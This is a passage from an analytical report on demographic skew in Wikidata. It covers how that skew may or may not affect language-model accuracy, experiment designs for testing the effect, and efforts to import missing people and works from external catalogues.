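| American | 31.5% | 9.54% | 4.3% |
| French | 3.9% | 5.77% | 0.8% |
| German | 3.6% | 6.53% | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 2.4% | 6.46% | 1.5% |

In the first two columns, Americans are more than three times as common in GPTKB as in Wikidata, while the other three nationalities are less common. The British are the second-largest group in GPTKB, at 12.4%. The two columns would probably be similar if GPT-4.1 had learned about people mainly from Wikidata. The differences fit a model that learned mostly from English-language text, though the English prompts may also have contributed.

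The first subject was the American engineer Vannevar Bush, but this probably made little difference. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) cites experiments in which changing the starting subject altered the results about as much as simply repeating the process.

The comparison with Wikidata is rough, because Kronk's sample probably includes only people with an English label and the model may mention some nationalities more readily than others. But neither problem is likely to explain a threefold difference for Americans. The shares of Indians (3.6%) and Chinese people (about 1%) are also far below their shares of the world's population, about 18% each.

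#### Accuracy for obscure subjects

Ghosh and colleagues had another language model check samples of the statements against web search results. It judged 75% of them true, and this share did not fall as the process moved further from its starting point, even though fewer of the subjects there had Wikidata records. Accuracy probably held steady because GPT-4.1 chose which facts to state, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that models recall less about obscure subjects. The researchers told it in the prompt that it might have only five or ten facts about a less popular subject, so it could state fewer facts without making more mistakes.

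The choice of reference source can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, following links from one subject to the next. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims in articles one link from the start but only 56% of those in articles six links away. The share it neither supported nor contradicted grew from 4% to 43%, while the share it contradicted never rose above 2%.

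A test that counts every unconfirmed claim as an error would therefore penalise a model for gaps in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia covers Vietnamese people less fully than Germans, the model would look less accurate about Vietnamese people even if it were equally accurate about both. However, some of the unconfirmed 43% may be invented.

### Accuracy by gender, nationality and profession

Gor and colleagues, who studied the people in four sets of test questions, also measured how accurately question-answering systems answered questions about each group. They found no significant relationship between nationality and accuracy in any set. Gender was significant only in Natural Questions, the set of Google searches, where the system did better on questions about women.

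| People in the question or answer | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 161 | 196 | 82% |
| Men | 433 | 610 | 71% |
| Both | 9 | 38 | 24% |

The advantage for women disappeared once the researchers accounted for profession and for features that make a question easier, such as beginning with "who". Profession was significant in three of the four sets. Questions about scientists were harder than average in Natural Questions and in the academic quiz set, but not in TriviaQA.

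These results do not rule out a gap in today's chatbots. The systems tested date from around 2020 and found their answers in passages of text, so the tests measured reading more than memory. There were also few questions about some groups. In the academic quiz set, accuracy was 55.6% on questions about Dutch people and 87.5% on questions about Irish people, yet the differences between nationalities were not statistically significant.

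DeepMind later ran a similar test on its dialogue model Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Researchers compared the model's answers with and without evidence retrieved from the web. The evidence usually made answers more accurate, but it had mixed effects on differences between groups. Across two question-answering datasets, it created a link between accuracy and gender in Natural Questions and removed one between accuracy and country in TriviaQA.

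In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) took the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name and used a program to sort the names into 12 groups by likely origin. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy varied considerably between groups. English names were the most common, but they were not the group on which the model was most accurate. Its wrong answers had about the same mix of name origins as the correct answers, so it was not generally replacing non-English names with English ones.

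Ming and colleagues conclude that a group's frequency does not by itself explain accuracy. But they measured how common each group was in SimpleQA, not in GPT-4o's training data, and a group with few questions in the test could still appear often in the training text. Their result therefore does not contradict the link between training text and recall. The program also guesses origin from names alone, so it would probably count an American called Tanaka as Japanese.

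How much people have written about someone may explain some differences that look like gender bias. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) found that GPT models were more likely to recall female Nobel winners than male ones, but less likely to recall female Oscar winners than male ones. On average, the female Nobel winners had 260% more search results than the male winners, while the female Oscar winners had 17% fewer. With only two prizes, the match between recall and search results could be a coincidence, but it fits what Kandpal and colleagues found.

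### References in AI search answers

AI search tools cite web pages, so researchers can compare the quality of their sources as well as their answers. *From Wikipedia to AI Answers*, a study presented at the 2026 Wikimania conference, compared Wikipedia's references with those given by Google Gemini and Perplexity Sonar. It covered 2,317 people whose English Wikipedia articles were considered for deletion between January and March 2025, and it judged the sources by Wikipedia's own ratings of how reliable publications are.

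Wikipedia editors were more likely to keep the articles about women than those about men, and the articles about women had better references. The study suggests that editors may demand stronger evidence before they accept an article about a woman. In the AI tools, answers about women had weaker references than answers about men. Overall, the tools' references were less reliable than Wikipedia's.

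The study presents this as a sign that imbalances in sources such as Wikipedia can pass into AI systems. But if the tools had simply inherited the quality of Wikipedia's references, their answers about women should have had better references than their answers about men, so something else must have reversed the pattern. The tools may have relied on other websites, where there may be less reliable material about these women, or their ranking systems may have favoured different kinds of pages for women and men.

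The sample also consists only of people whose notability editors had questioned, so it leaves out famous people and anyone who never had an article. The conference summary gives the direction of the differences but not their size. The study covers Wikipedia articles rather than Wikidata records, so it is only indirect evidence about knowledge graphs.

### Whether propagation is "well established"

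Papers on bias in knowledge graphs often take for granted that this bias passes into AI systems. Kronk, for example, calls it "well established" that biases in knowledge graphs pass directly into the AI systems that use them, and cites two works, neither of which is a strong basis for such a general claim.

The first is the 2025 journal paper on Fair-RGNN, Chuang and colleagues' method for reducing gender gaps in link prediction. In their 2022 paper on the method, they compared models trained on the same graph with and without a correction. The comparison shows that predictions from a graph can differ by gender and that the training method affects the size of the difference. It does not show what would happen if the graph included more women, and they did not test chatbots.

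The second is a 2023 literature review by Reyero Lobo and colleagues on bias in AI and Semantic Web technologies, the standards behind many knowledge graphs. As with Kraft and Usbeck's survey, its conclusions are only as strong as the experiments it covers.

Kronk could have cited better evidence for part of the claim. Radstok and colleagues' rebalancing experiment and the fact-deletion experiments both show that changing a graph changes a system's output. But they cover embeddings and retrieval, and do not show that Wikidata's skew noticeably affects a chatbot that learned mostly from text.

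Kronk also cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited or paraphrased Wikipedia for 58% of factual questions and requests for definitions. This is good evidence that chatbots depend on Wikipedia, but not that they give worse answers about the groups Wikipedia covers less, or that Wikidata has a similar influence.

### The shared-cause problem

People with little written about them are less likely to have a Wikidata record, and models learn less about them from text. A model could therefore do worse on people without records even if it had never used Wikidata. In the invented example below, the amount written about people affects both whether they have a record and how well a model answers questions about them, but the record itself has no effect on the answers.

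| | People | With a record | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much written about them | 500 | 450 | 80% |
| Little written about them | 500 | 150 | 40% |

The model would be right for 70% of the people with records and 45% of those without. Adding the 400 missing records would not change this 25-point gap, even though it looks like skew passing from the knowledge graph into the model. If one group had more people with little written about them, it would have fewer records and the model's answers about it would be less accurate.

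Similarly, Gor and colleagues found that accuracy was consistently low for people whose nationality, profession or gender was missing from Wikidata. The systems they tested took their answers from text, not from Wikidata records, so the missing statements cannot have caused the errors. Probably either these people were more obscure, or the program that matched names to records had chosen the wrong person.

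The same subjects tend to be obscure in different collections of text, so switching collections does not solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five collections, including Wikipedia, and ranked the questions by that count in each one. Every pair of rankings scored between 0.87 and 0.97 for agreement, where 1 is a perfect match.

#### Comparing similar people

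Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing pairs of people who are alike except that only one has a Wikidata record. For example, they could pair two Brazilian chemists of the same age and gender with about the same number of web pages about them. In the invented example, comparing only people with similar amounts written about them would make the 25-point gap disappear.

*Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* comes fairly close to this design in its two prize comparisons. It matched women and men by the prize they won, but not by the amount written about them, which differed greatly. Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, used a looser comparison. They built a system that writes biographies from web pages and compared its results for 1,500 women with its results for biographies in general. The web had less information about the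 women, so gender and the amount of text varied together.

Comparisons of even well-matched pairs can be misleading because editors do not choose whom to add at random. The chemist with a record may have recently won an award or have a more distinctive name. Researchers can match people only on traits they know about and can measure.

#### Turning the graph on and off

If a system retrieves facts when it answers, researchers can ask the same questions with and without access to the graph. The effect on a gap between two groups is

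change in gap = gap with the graph − gap without the graph

Suppose that without the graph, a model is 7 points less accurate about women than about men, and with the graph it is 12 points less accurate. Access to the graph then widens the gap by 5 points. The model's training is the same in both tests, so differences in its training text cannot explain the change. DeepMind tested Sparrow this way, but with web pages instead of a graph.

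The 5-point gap might still not come from missing records, since the entity linker could be worse at matching women's names. To check, researchers could add the missing women to a private copy of the graph and repeat the test. If the gap shrank, the missing records would be at least part of the cause.

For facts learned in training, researchers would have to train the model again, as Kandpal and colleagues did for ordinary text.

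#### Adding records at random

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial chatbots or control which sources they search, but they can edit Wikidata. Researchers could list people who qualify for a Wikidata record but do not have one, then create records for a random half of them. They would ask several AI systems about everyone on the list before and after creating the records. A year later, they would add records for the other half, so the experiment would not leave anyone out permanently.

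Random selection makes the two halves similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured. If the answers improved more for people with new records, the records would be the likely cause. With 350 people in each half, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 30% to 40%. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, would take almost 1,400 people in each half.

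None of the studies described above added records at random. In an experiment that did, other editors might create records for people in the comparison half, which would make the effect look smaller. A search tool could pick up a new record within days, but a model without search would not reflect it until its developer trained a new version. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the questions over many months, since finding no effect after a few weeks would be weak evidence about later models.

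## Adding missing people from external catalogues

The most direct way to reduce coverage skew is to add the people missing from a graph. Volunteers can do this one record at a time, but an external catalogue, such as a biographical dictionary, supplies hundreds or thousands of names at once. The difficult step is reconciliation, deciding for each name whether the graph already has that person and, if so, under which identifier.

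### The trial with Black scientists

Shaik and colleagues tried this in 2021 with their list of 112 Black scientists. For each scientist, the list has fields for a name, years of birth and death, an occupation, inventions and achievements, and a Wikipedia link. The procedure would also work for other groups:

1. Find a catalogue of people from a group that the graph under-represents.
2. Run a program that compares each entry with Wikidata and ranks five possible records for the person and five for the occupation.
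3. Check the matches by hand.
4. Create a record, with a new identifier, for anyone who does not have one.
5. Upload the new records and facts with a bot.

They completed the first three steps. The paper gives the results as percentages, and the counts in the table are the whole numbers that match those percentages.

| Result | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Right record ranked first | 105 (93.75%) | 71 (59.17%) |
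| Right record on the list but not first (ranking error) | 5 (4.47%) | 42 (35.00%) |
| Right record not on the list (candidate generation error) | 2 (1.79%) | 7 (5.83%) |

A reviewer can fix a ranking error quickly by picking the right record from the five candidates. A candidate generation error takes more work, because the reviewer has to search Wikidata to find out whether the program missed a record or none exists.

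The program probably did worse on occupations because a word such as "engineer" can match many things in Wikidata, including the titles of books and films. Limiting matches to occupation records might prevent many of these errors. Without the manual check, about four in ten of the occupations would have been wrong.

Almost everyone on the list seems to have had a record already. The program found the right record for 110 of the 112 people, so at most two were missing. This is unsurprising, because the list had Wikipedia links and most people with a Wikipedia article also have a Wikidata record. The trial therefore tested how well the program matches people to existing records, but hardly tested whether it can detect that someone has none. Uploading the list would have added facts about many scientists but only one or two new people.

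#### What wrong matches do to a graph

A false match attaches one person's facts to another person's record. If a program matched the scientist Earl S. Bell to the pole vaulter Earl Bell, Wikidata would list the scientist's inventions under the pole vaulter. The scientist would still have no record, and later importers might skip him because his catalogue entry would appear to be matched already.

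A duplicate is a second record for someone who already has one. It splits the person's facts between two identifiers, so a search may find only some of them. An audit also counts the person twice, which makes the group's coverage look better than it is. Editors can merge duplicates fairly easily, but undoing a false match takes longer because they have to work out which facts belong to whom.

Even an accurate matching program can create many duplicates and leave out many missing people if most people in the catalogue are already in the graph. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in a catalogue already have records. The program overlooks the records of 27 of them and matches the other 873 correctly. Of the 100 people without records, it matches 20 to other people's records and correctly reports 80 as missing. It is right about 95.3% of the catalogue. But a bot that relied on it would create 107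 records, of which 27 (about a quarter) would be duplicates, and a fifth of the missing people would still be missing.

Library identifiers can reveal both kinds of error. A weekly newsletter from Wikidata (2026) describes a volunteer project that looks for records with more than one identifier from the Library of Congress's name file, and for identifiers that appear on more than one record. A record with several identifiers may combine two people, and an identifier on several records may mean that one person has been entered twice. This check helps only with people the library has catalogued.

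#### What happened to the bot

Shaik and colleagues said that their data was ready to insert and that they had started to register a bot called MinorityBot. Their poster, *Race and Country Bias in Wikidata*, still lists the bot as a future step, along with matching lists of Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic or Latino scientists. It is unclear whether the bot ever ran. The trial therefore provides evidence about matching names, but it does not show that an import reduced Wikidata's skew.

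### Adding books instead of people

A larger project, described in *The URW-KG* (Stranisci, Spillo and colleagues, 2022), used catalogues to add works by writers who already had Wikidata records. It started with 194,346 writers in Wikidata born since 1808. It classified writers as "Transnational" if they were born in a former colony or belonged to an ethnic minority in a Western country, and the rest as Western. Only 9% were Transnational. The definition includes some unexpected people, such as Italo Calvino, an Italian novelist born in Cuba.

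The researchers then collected the writers' works from Open Library and Goodreads, two websites that catalogue books, and further details from Google Books.

| | Works in Wikidata | Works after the additions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western writers | 136,995 | 1,113,841 | 8.1 times |
| Transnational writers | 8,380 | 112,110 | 13.4 times |
| All writers | 145,375 | 1,225,951 | 8.4 times |
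| Transnational share | 5.8% | 9.1% | |

The paper says that the outside sources have 16 times more works than Wikidata, but its own counts give a ratio of about 8. The additions narrowed the gap because Transnational writers gained proportionally more. One of them, Clarissa Minnie Thompson Allen, wrote one of the first novels by an African American woman. Wikidata had a record for her but did not list her work.

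The project built a separate graph, the Under-Represented Writers Knowledge Graph, and did not change Wikidata. It added no writers, so anyone missing from Wikidata is also missing from the new graph. The researchers kept the list of people fixed because they considered the outside sources more prone to error, and because this let them compare the number of works for the same writers.

#### How strict matching can leave people out

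The matching rules may also have favoured some writers. For Open Library, the researchers required an exact match on name and year of birth. For Goodreads, they discarded every name shared by more than one author, which prevents false matches but excludes people with common names. This could affect Vietnamese writers more than most.

Stranisci, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023), in *The World Literature Knowledge Graph*, measured this trade-off in a later version of the graph. They scored the similarity of each pair of names as

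similarity = 2 × (number of matching characters) / (total characters in both names)

All 14 characters of "Esther Salaman", counting the space, match characters in "Esther Polianowsky Salaman", which has 26, so the score is 2 × 14 / (14 + 26) = 0.7. The researchers checked samples of 100 pairs by hand and found that 77% of links scoring from 0.5 to 0.6 were correct, as were 89% of those scoring from 0.6 to 0.7. They discarded all links scoring below 0.7.

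That choice removed many wrong links, but it also removed correct ones, including about nine in ten of those just below the threshold. The people affected are those whose names vary between sources, probably including many women who published under both a birth name and a married name, and writers whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Checking the uncertain pairs by hand would recover some of the correct links.

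The 2023 version has about 971,000 works, because it includes only works that at least one reader had rated or marked as read. Thirteen teachers, researchers and publishing professionals tried it and found it useful for discovering new writers. They also found a few errors. For example, the graph listed Stephan Hermlin, who translated Voltaire's *Candide* into German, as the author of the translated book. This mistake came from Goodreads.

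#### Extracting facts from Wikipedia

The same group also used language models to find facts about writers' lives in English Wikipedia, such as where a writer studied (Stranisci, Patti and Damiano, *Reducing the Underrepresentation of Transnational Writers through Biographical Event Extraction*). They report that this added facts about all writers and shifted the balance towards Transnational ones.

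Daniele Metilli, who reviewed the paper for a journal in 2023, objected that the extracted facts were not ready for Wikidata. The program gave names as plain text instead of linking them to records, so "Nottingham" could mean the city or either of its universities. It also gave one writer's place of study as "BFA", which is a degree. Metilli also pointed out that Wikidata's guidance does not accept Wikipedia as a source, and that Transnational writers still had less coverage afterwards. Another reviewer noted that there may be little text about these writers to extract facts from. The journal asked for a major revision.

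### How many records parity would require

Closing Wikidata's gender gap would take far more records than any of these projects handled. In Kronk's sample, 5,222,308 people have a stated gender, of whom 28.71% (about 1.50 million) are women and 71.27% (about 3.72 million) are men. Equal numbers would require adding about 2.22 million women.

The number depends heavily on the target. If there are *W* women and *M* men, and the target share of women is *t*, the number of women to add is

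women to add = *M* × *t* / (1 − *t*) − *W*

The table applies this to Kronk's sample and to all of Wikidata, using Martel and Villeneuve's shares for June 2024 and assuming 10 million people.

| Target share of women | Women to add to Kronk's sample | Women to add to all of Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96,000 | 490,000 |
| 40% | 980,000 | 1.9 million |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 3.9 million |

Koren roughly estimated that women should make up about 30% of a reference work with 12 million biographies. Adding people from catalogues could realistically close most of the gap to that 30%. Reaching 50% would mean finding millions of women who qualify for a record, and there may not be enough published sources about them.

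These figures also hold only if editors add no new records about men. If half of all new records were about women, women's share would rise towards 50% but never reach it. Raising the share in Kronk's sample from 28.7% to 30% this way would take about 336,000 new records.

### What volunteer programmes have changed

Volunteers have added many more people than the academic projects have. Women in Red, founded in 2015, encourages editors to write Wikipedia articles about women. Its members compile and work through lists of red links, which mark articles nobody has written yet. The project created about 175,000 articles in five years. Women's share of the biographies on English Wikipedia rose from about 15% in July 2015 to 20% in December 2024.

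Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since other editors also write about women. The best evidence for the project's influence comes from a 2026 study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar, which Kronk cites. Among biology professors at leading US research universities, men were more likely than women to have a Wikipedia biography in 2018, but less likely by 2022. Volunteers connected with Women in Red wrote nearly half of the women's biographies. This shows that a campaign can close a gap in a small, well-defined group that has plenty of published sources.

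Since 2014, Art+Feminism has organised events where people edit Wikipedia together, mainly to improve its coverage of women artists. More than 20,000 people have taken part, and they have created or improved over 100,000 articles. That total includes improvements to existing articles, so it overstates how many people the events have added to Wikipedia. In 2015, 1,300 volunteers produced 334 new articles on female artists, or about one for every four volunteers. Kronk also recommends AfroCROWD, which works to improve Wikipedia's coverage of Black history and culture, but gives no figures for its results.

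At Women in Red's rate of about 35,000 articles a year, adding 2.2 million women would take more than 60 years. Language models could write articles much faster, but the journalist Emanuel Maiberg reports that English Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 in March 2026 to prohibit this. Editors may still use the models to suggest small corrections to their own writing.

Campaigns and catalogue imports complement each other. An import can create thousands of short records, and volunteers can then write articles about the people with the best sources. Those articles would also bring the people into Wikidata's vector search.

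### Which catalogues would help

An import raises a group's share of the graph only if the group makes up a larger share of the new records than of the existing ones. Women were 14.4% of the biographies in the 80 reference works that Martel and Villeneuve studied. Importing a typical reference work in full would probably lower women's share of Wikidata, even though it would add some women. An importer who wants to reduce the gender gap would have to choose a catalogue of women or import only the women from a general one.

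Importing people from a catalogue can also reduce one skew and increase another. A dictionary of British women scientists, for example, would raise the shares of both women and Europeans. Importers should therefore check the balance of the missing people by gender, country and period before uploading them.

Book catalogues have similar problems. Stranisci, Patti and Damiano argue in *User-Generated World Literatures* that users of digital literary archives influence which authors are visible there. Daniil and Hollink found that American authors are overrepresented in a dataset of book ratings that researchers use to test recommender systems, especially among the most popular books. A catalogue that includes only books with reader ratings, like the 2023 literature graph, will tend to omit writers whose readers do not use book-rating websites.

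### Sources and notability

Wikidata needs sources that other people can check. According to a copy of the Wikidata page, its guidance rules out most unpublished material. A published biographical dictionary can serve as the source for each new record. An anonymous table on a website is much weaker evidence, so an importer might have to find a better source for every person in it.

Adding missing people is hardest when earlier writers ignored them. A speaker at WikidataCon (2019) found that publications suitable for citation were less likely to cover women, particularly scientists from before 1950. The speaker suggested using Wikidata to direct researchers to these women so that the researchers could write the missing sources. A short record with one good reference could therefore be worth creating even if it can't yet be used to answer many questions.

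Wikidata's rules on who qualifies for a record may change. Its newsletters report that editors began discussing a reform of the notability policy in January 2026 and opened a second round in March, which included a possible policy on self-promotion. Stricter rules would help keep out people who write their own records, but they could also exclude people with few sources.

### Permission and capacity

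Importers also need the community's approval to run a bot, because an error in a script can affect thousands of records before anyone notices. Wikidata's developers have planned discussions about a separate policy on mass editing. Editors could judge an import more easily if they could inspect a small trial upload before the import became too large to correct.

Wikidata's infrastructure is another constraint. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, writes that Wikidata has turned away institutions and large uploads since 2015 because its query software could not handle them. That software has had no major update since Amazon hired its developers. Bluerasberry declares an interest as a developer of Scholia, a website that relies on Wikidata's records of academic papers.

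In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation moved these papers, about a third of Wikidata's content, into a separate graph for queries. Bluerasberry says the split delays a crash by about two years if restrictions on imports continue. The foundation plans to replace the software with one of two candidates by summer 2027. Bluerasberry says both have 10 to 100 times the current software's capacity, although a commenter on the article questioned this.

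People are not the main burden on the system, and adding 2.2 million women would increase Wikidata's 119 million entries by less than 2%. Limits on imports could still affect a project that adds people. The split also creates a particular problem for scientists, because a query that combines a scientist's biography with their papers now has to search both graphs. Bluerasberry considers this too difficult in practice. A new record may therefore be less useful for finding a scientist's work than before the split.

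### Labelling ethnicity, sexuality and gender

An audit of Wikidata may not count someone as Black just because they were added from a catalogue of Black scientists. The audit needs a statement of ethnicity, and Wikidata's *ethnic group (P172)* property requires a "VERY high standard of proof". For a real person, this generally means that the person has claimed the ethnicity or that scholars widely agree on it. One compiler's decision to include someone in a list may not meet that standard.

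The list that Shaik and colleagues used also had no separate fields for gender or citizenship. If a bot uploaded only what the list contained, Earl S. Bell's new record would lack the statements that audits use to sort people by race, gender and country. A search for his name could find him in Wikidata, but Wikidata's measured skew would not change. An importer could record in each person's entry that the catalogue describes them. Researchers could then find everyone from that source, and the importer would not have to state anyone's ethnicity.

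CityGraph's *sexual orientation (P91)* has a similar rule, whose wording appears to come from Wikidata. Editors may add a statement only if the person has made it unambiguously or historians have widely agreed on it after the person's death. A related definition on the MaRDI portal covers properties that may violate the privacy of living people, which editors should generally use only for facts that are widely known or that the person has openly shared.

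Gender has weaker protection, as American Libraries reported in 2022 that Wikidata did not list "sex or gender" among the properties that could violate privacy. Metilli and Paolini, in *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, criticise the property for treating sex and gender as the same thing. A catalogue that lists only "M" or "F" may be wrong about trans and non-binary people, and a bot would copy the error into every record it created for them. Metilli and Paolini also report that 75% of the editors in a 2021 survey were men and 2.9% were non-binary, so few of the people who set these rules have direct experience of the problem.

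Nerissa Lindsey, who studied how organisations handle gender in Wikidata, warns that others could also use personal data for surveillance and targeting. A list of living gay people, for example, could endanger those in countries that criminalise homosexuality. Importers can reduce the risk by starting with people who have died, or by leaving out sensitive facts that users are unlikely to need. But then nobody will be able to measure some groups' coverage accurately.

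### Whether the additions reach AI systems

A program that queries Wikidata directly can use a new record soon after an editor creates it. Vector search can return the record only after the search index is next updated, and embeddings and language models can reflect it only after more training.

Research datasets may take even longer to include new records. The literature graph had exactly 194,346 writers in both 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the researchers used the same copy of Wikidata. If so, a writer added to Wikidata in 2023 would have been missing from that year's graph.

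Adding people also helps less when their records contain little information. A system could use a record with only a name, two dates and an occupation to include someone in a list of microbiologists, but not to answer a question about where that person studied.

None of the papers on these imports tested an AI system before and after adding missing people. In the closest experiment, Stranisci and colleagues trained embeddings on three samples, one each from Wikidata, Open Library and Goodreads. They took 250 Western writers from each sample, listed the writers with the most similar vectors, and counted how many were Transnational. The table shows the range across four embedding methods and three list lengths.

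| Sample | Transnational writers in the sample | Transnational writers in the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 8.6% | 8.2% to 8.7% |
| Open Library | 9.8% | 9.3% to 9.9% |
| Goodreads | 35.1% | 32.6% to 35.4% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the added data exposes users to more Transnational writers. But in every sample, the lists contained about the same share of Transnational writers as the sample itself, as they would if writers were chosen at random. The experiment mainly shows that a sample with more Transnational writers produces lists with more of them. It does not show that adding works to the graph made existing writers easier to find.

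Two literature scholars who looked up writers in the embeddings also found that the similarities seemed to depend more on which website the data came from than on the writers' themes or lives. In 2023, the researchers who built the graph said they planned to test whether it makes book recommendations fairer. In *Curated Datasets For Literary Tourism*, Begliuomini, Crisan and colleagues (2025) combined the graph with data on writers inspired by European mountains.

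In a better experiment, researchers would train the embeddings twice on the same writers, first with only the works in Wikidata and then with the added works included. If Transnational writers appeared more often in the second set of lists, the added works would be the likely cause. To measure the effect of adding people, the researchers would also have to include writers missing from Wikidata, whom this graph excludes by design.
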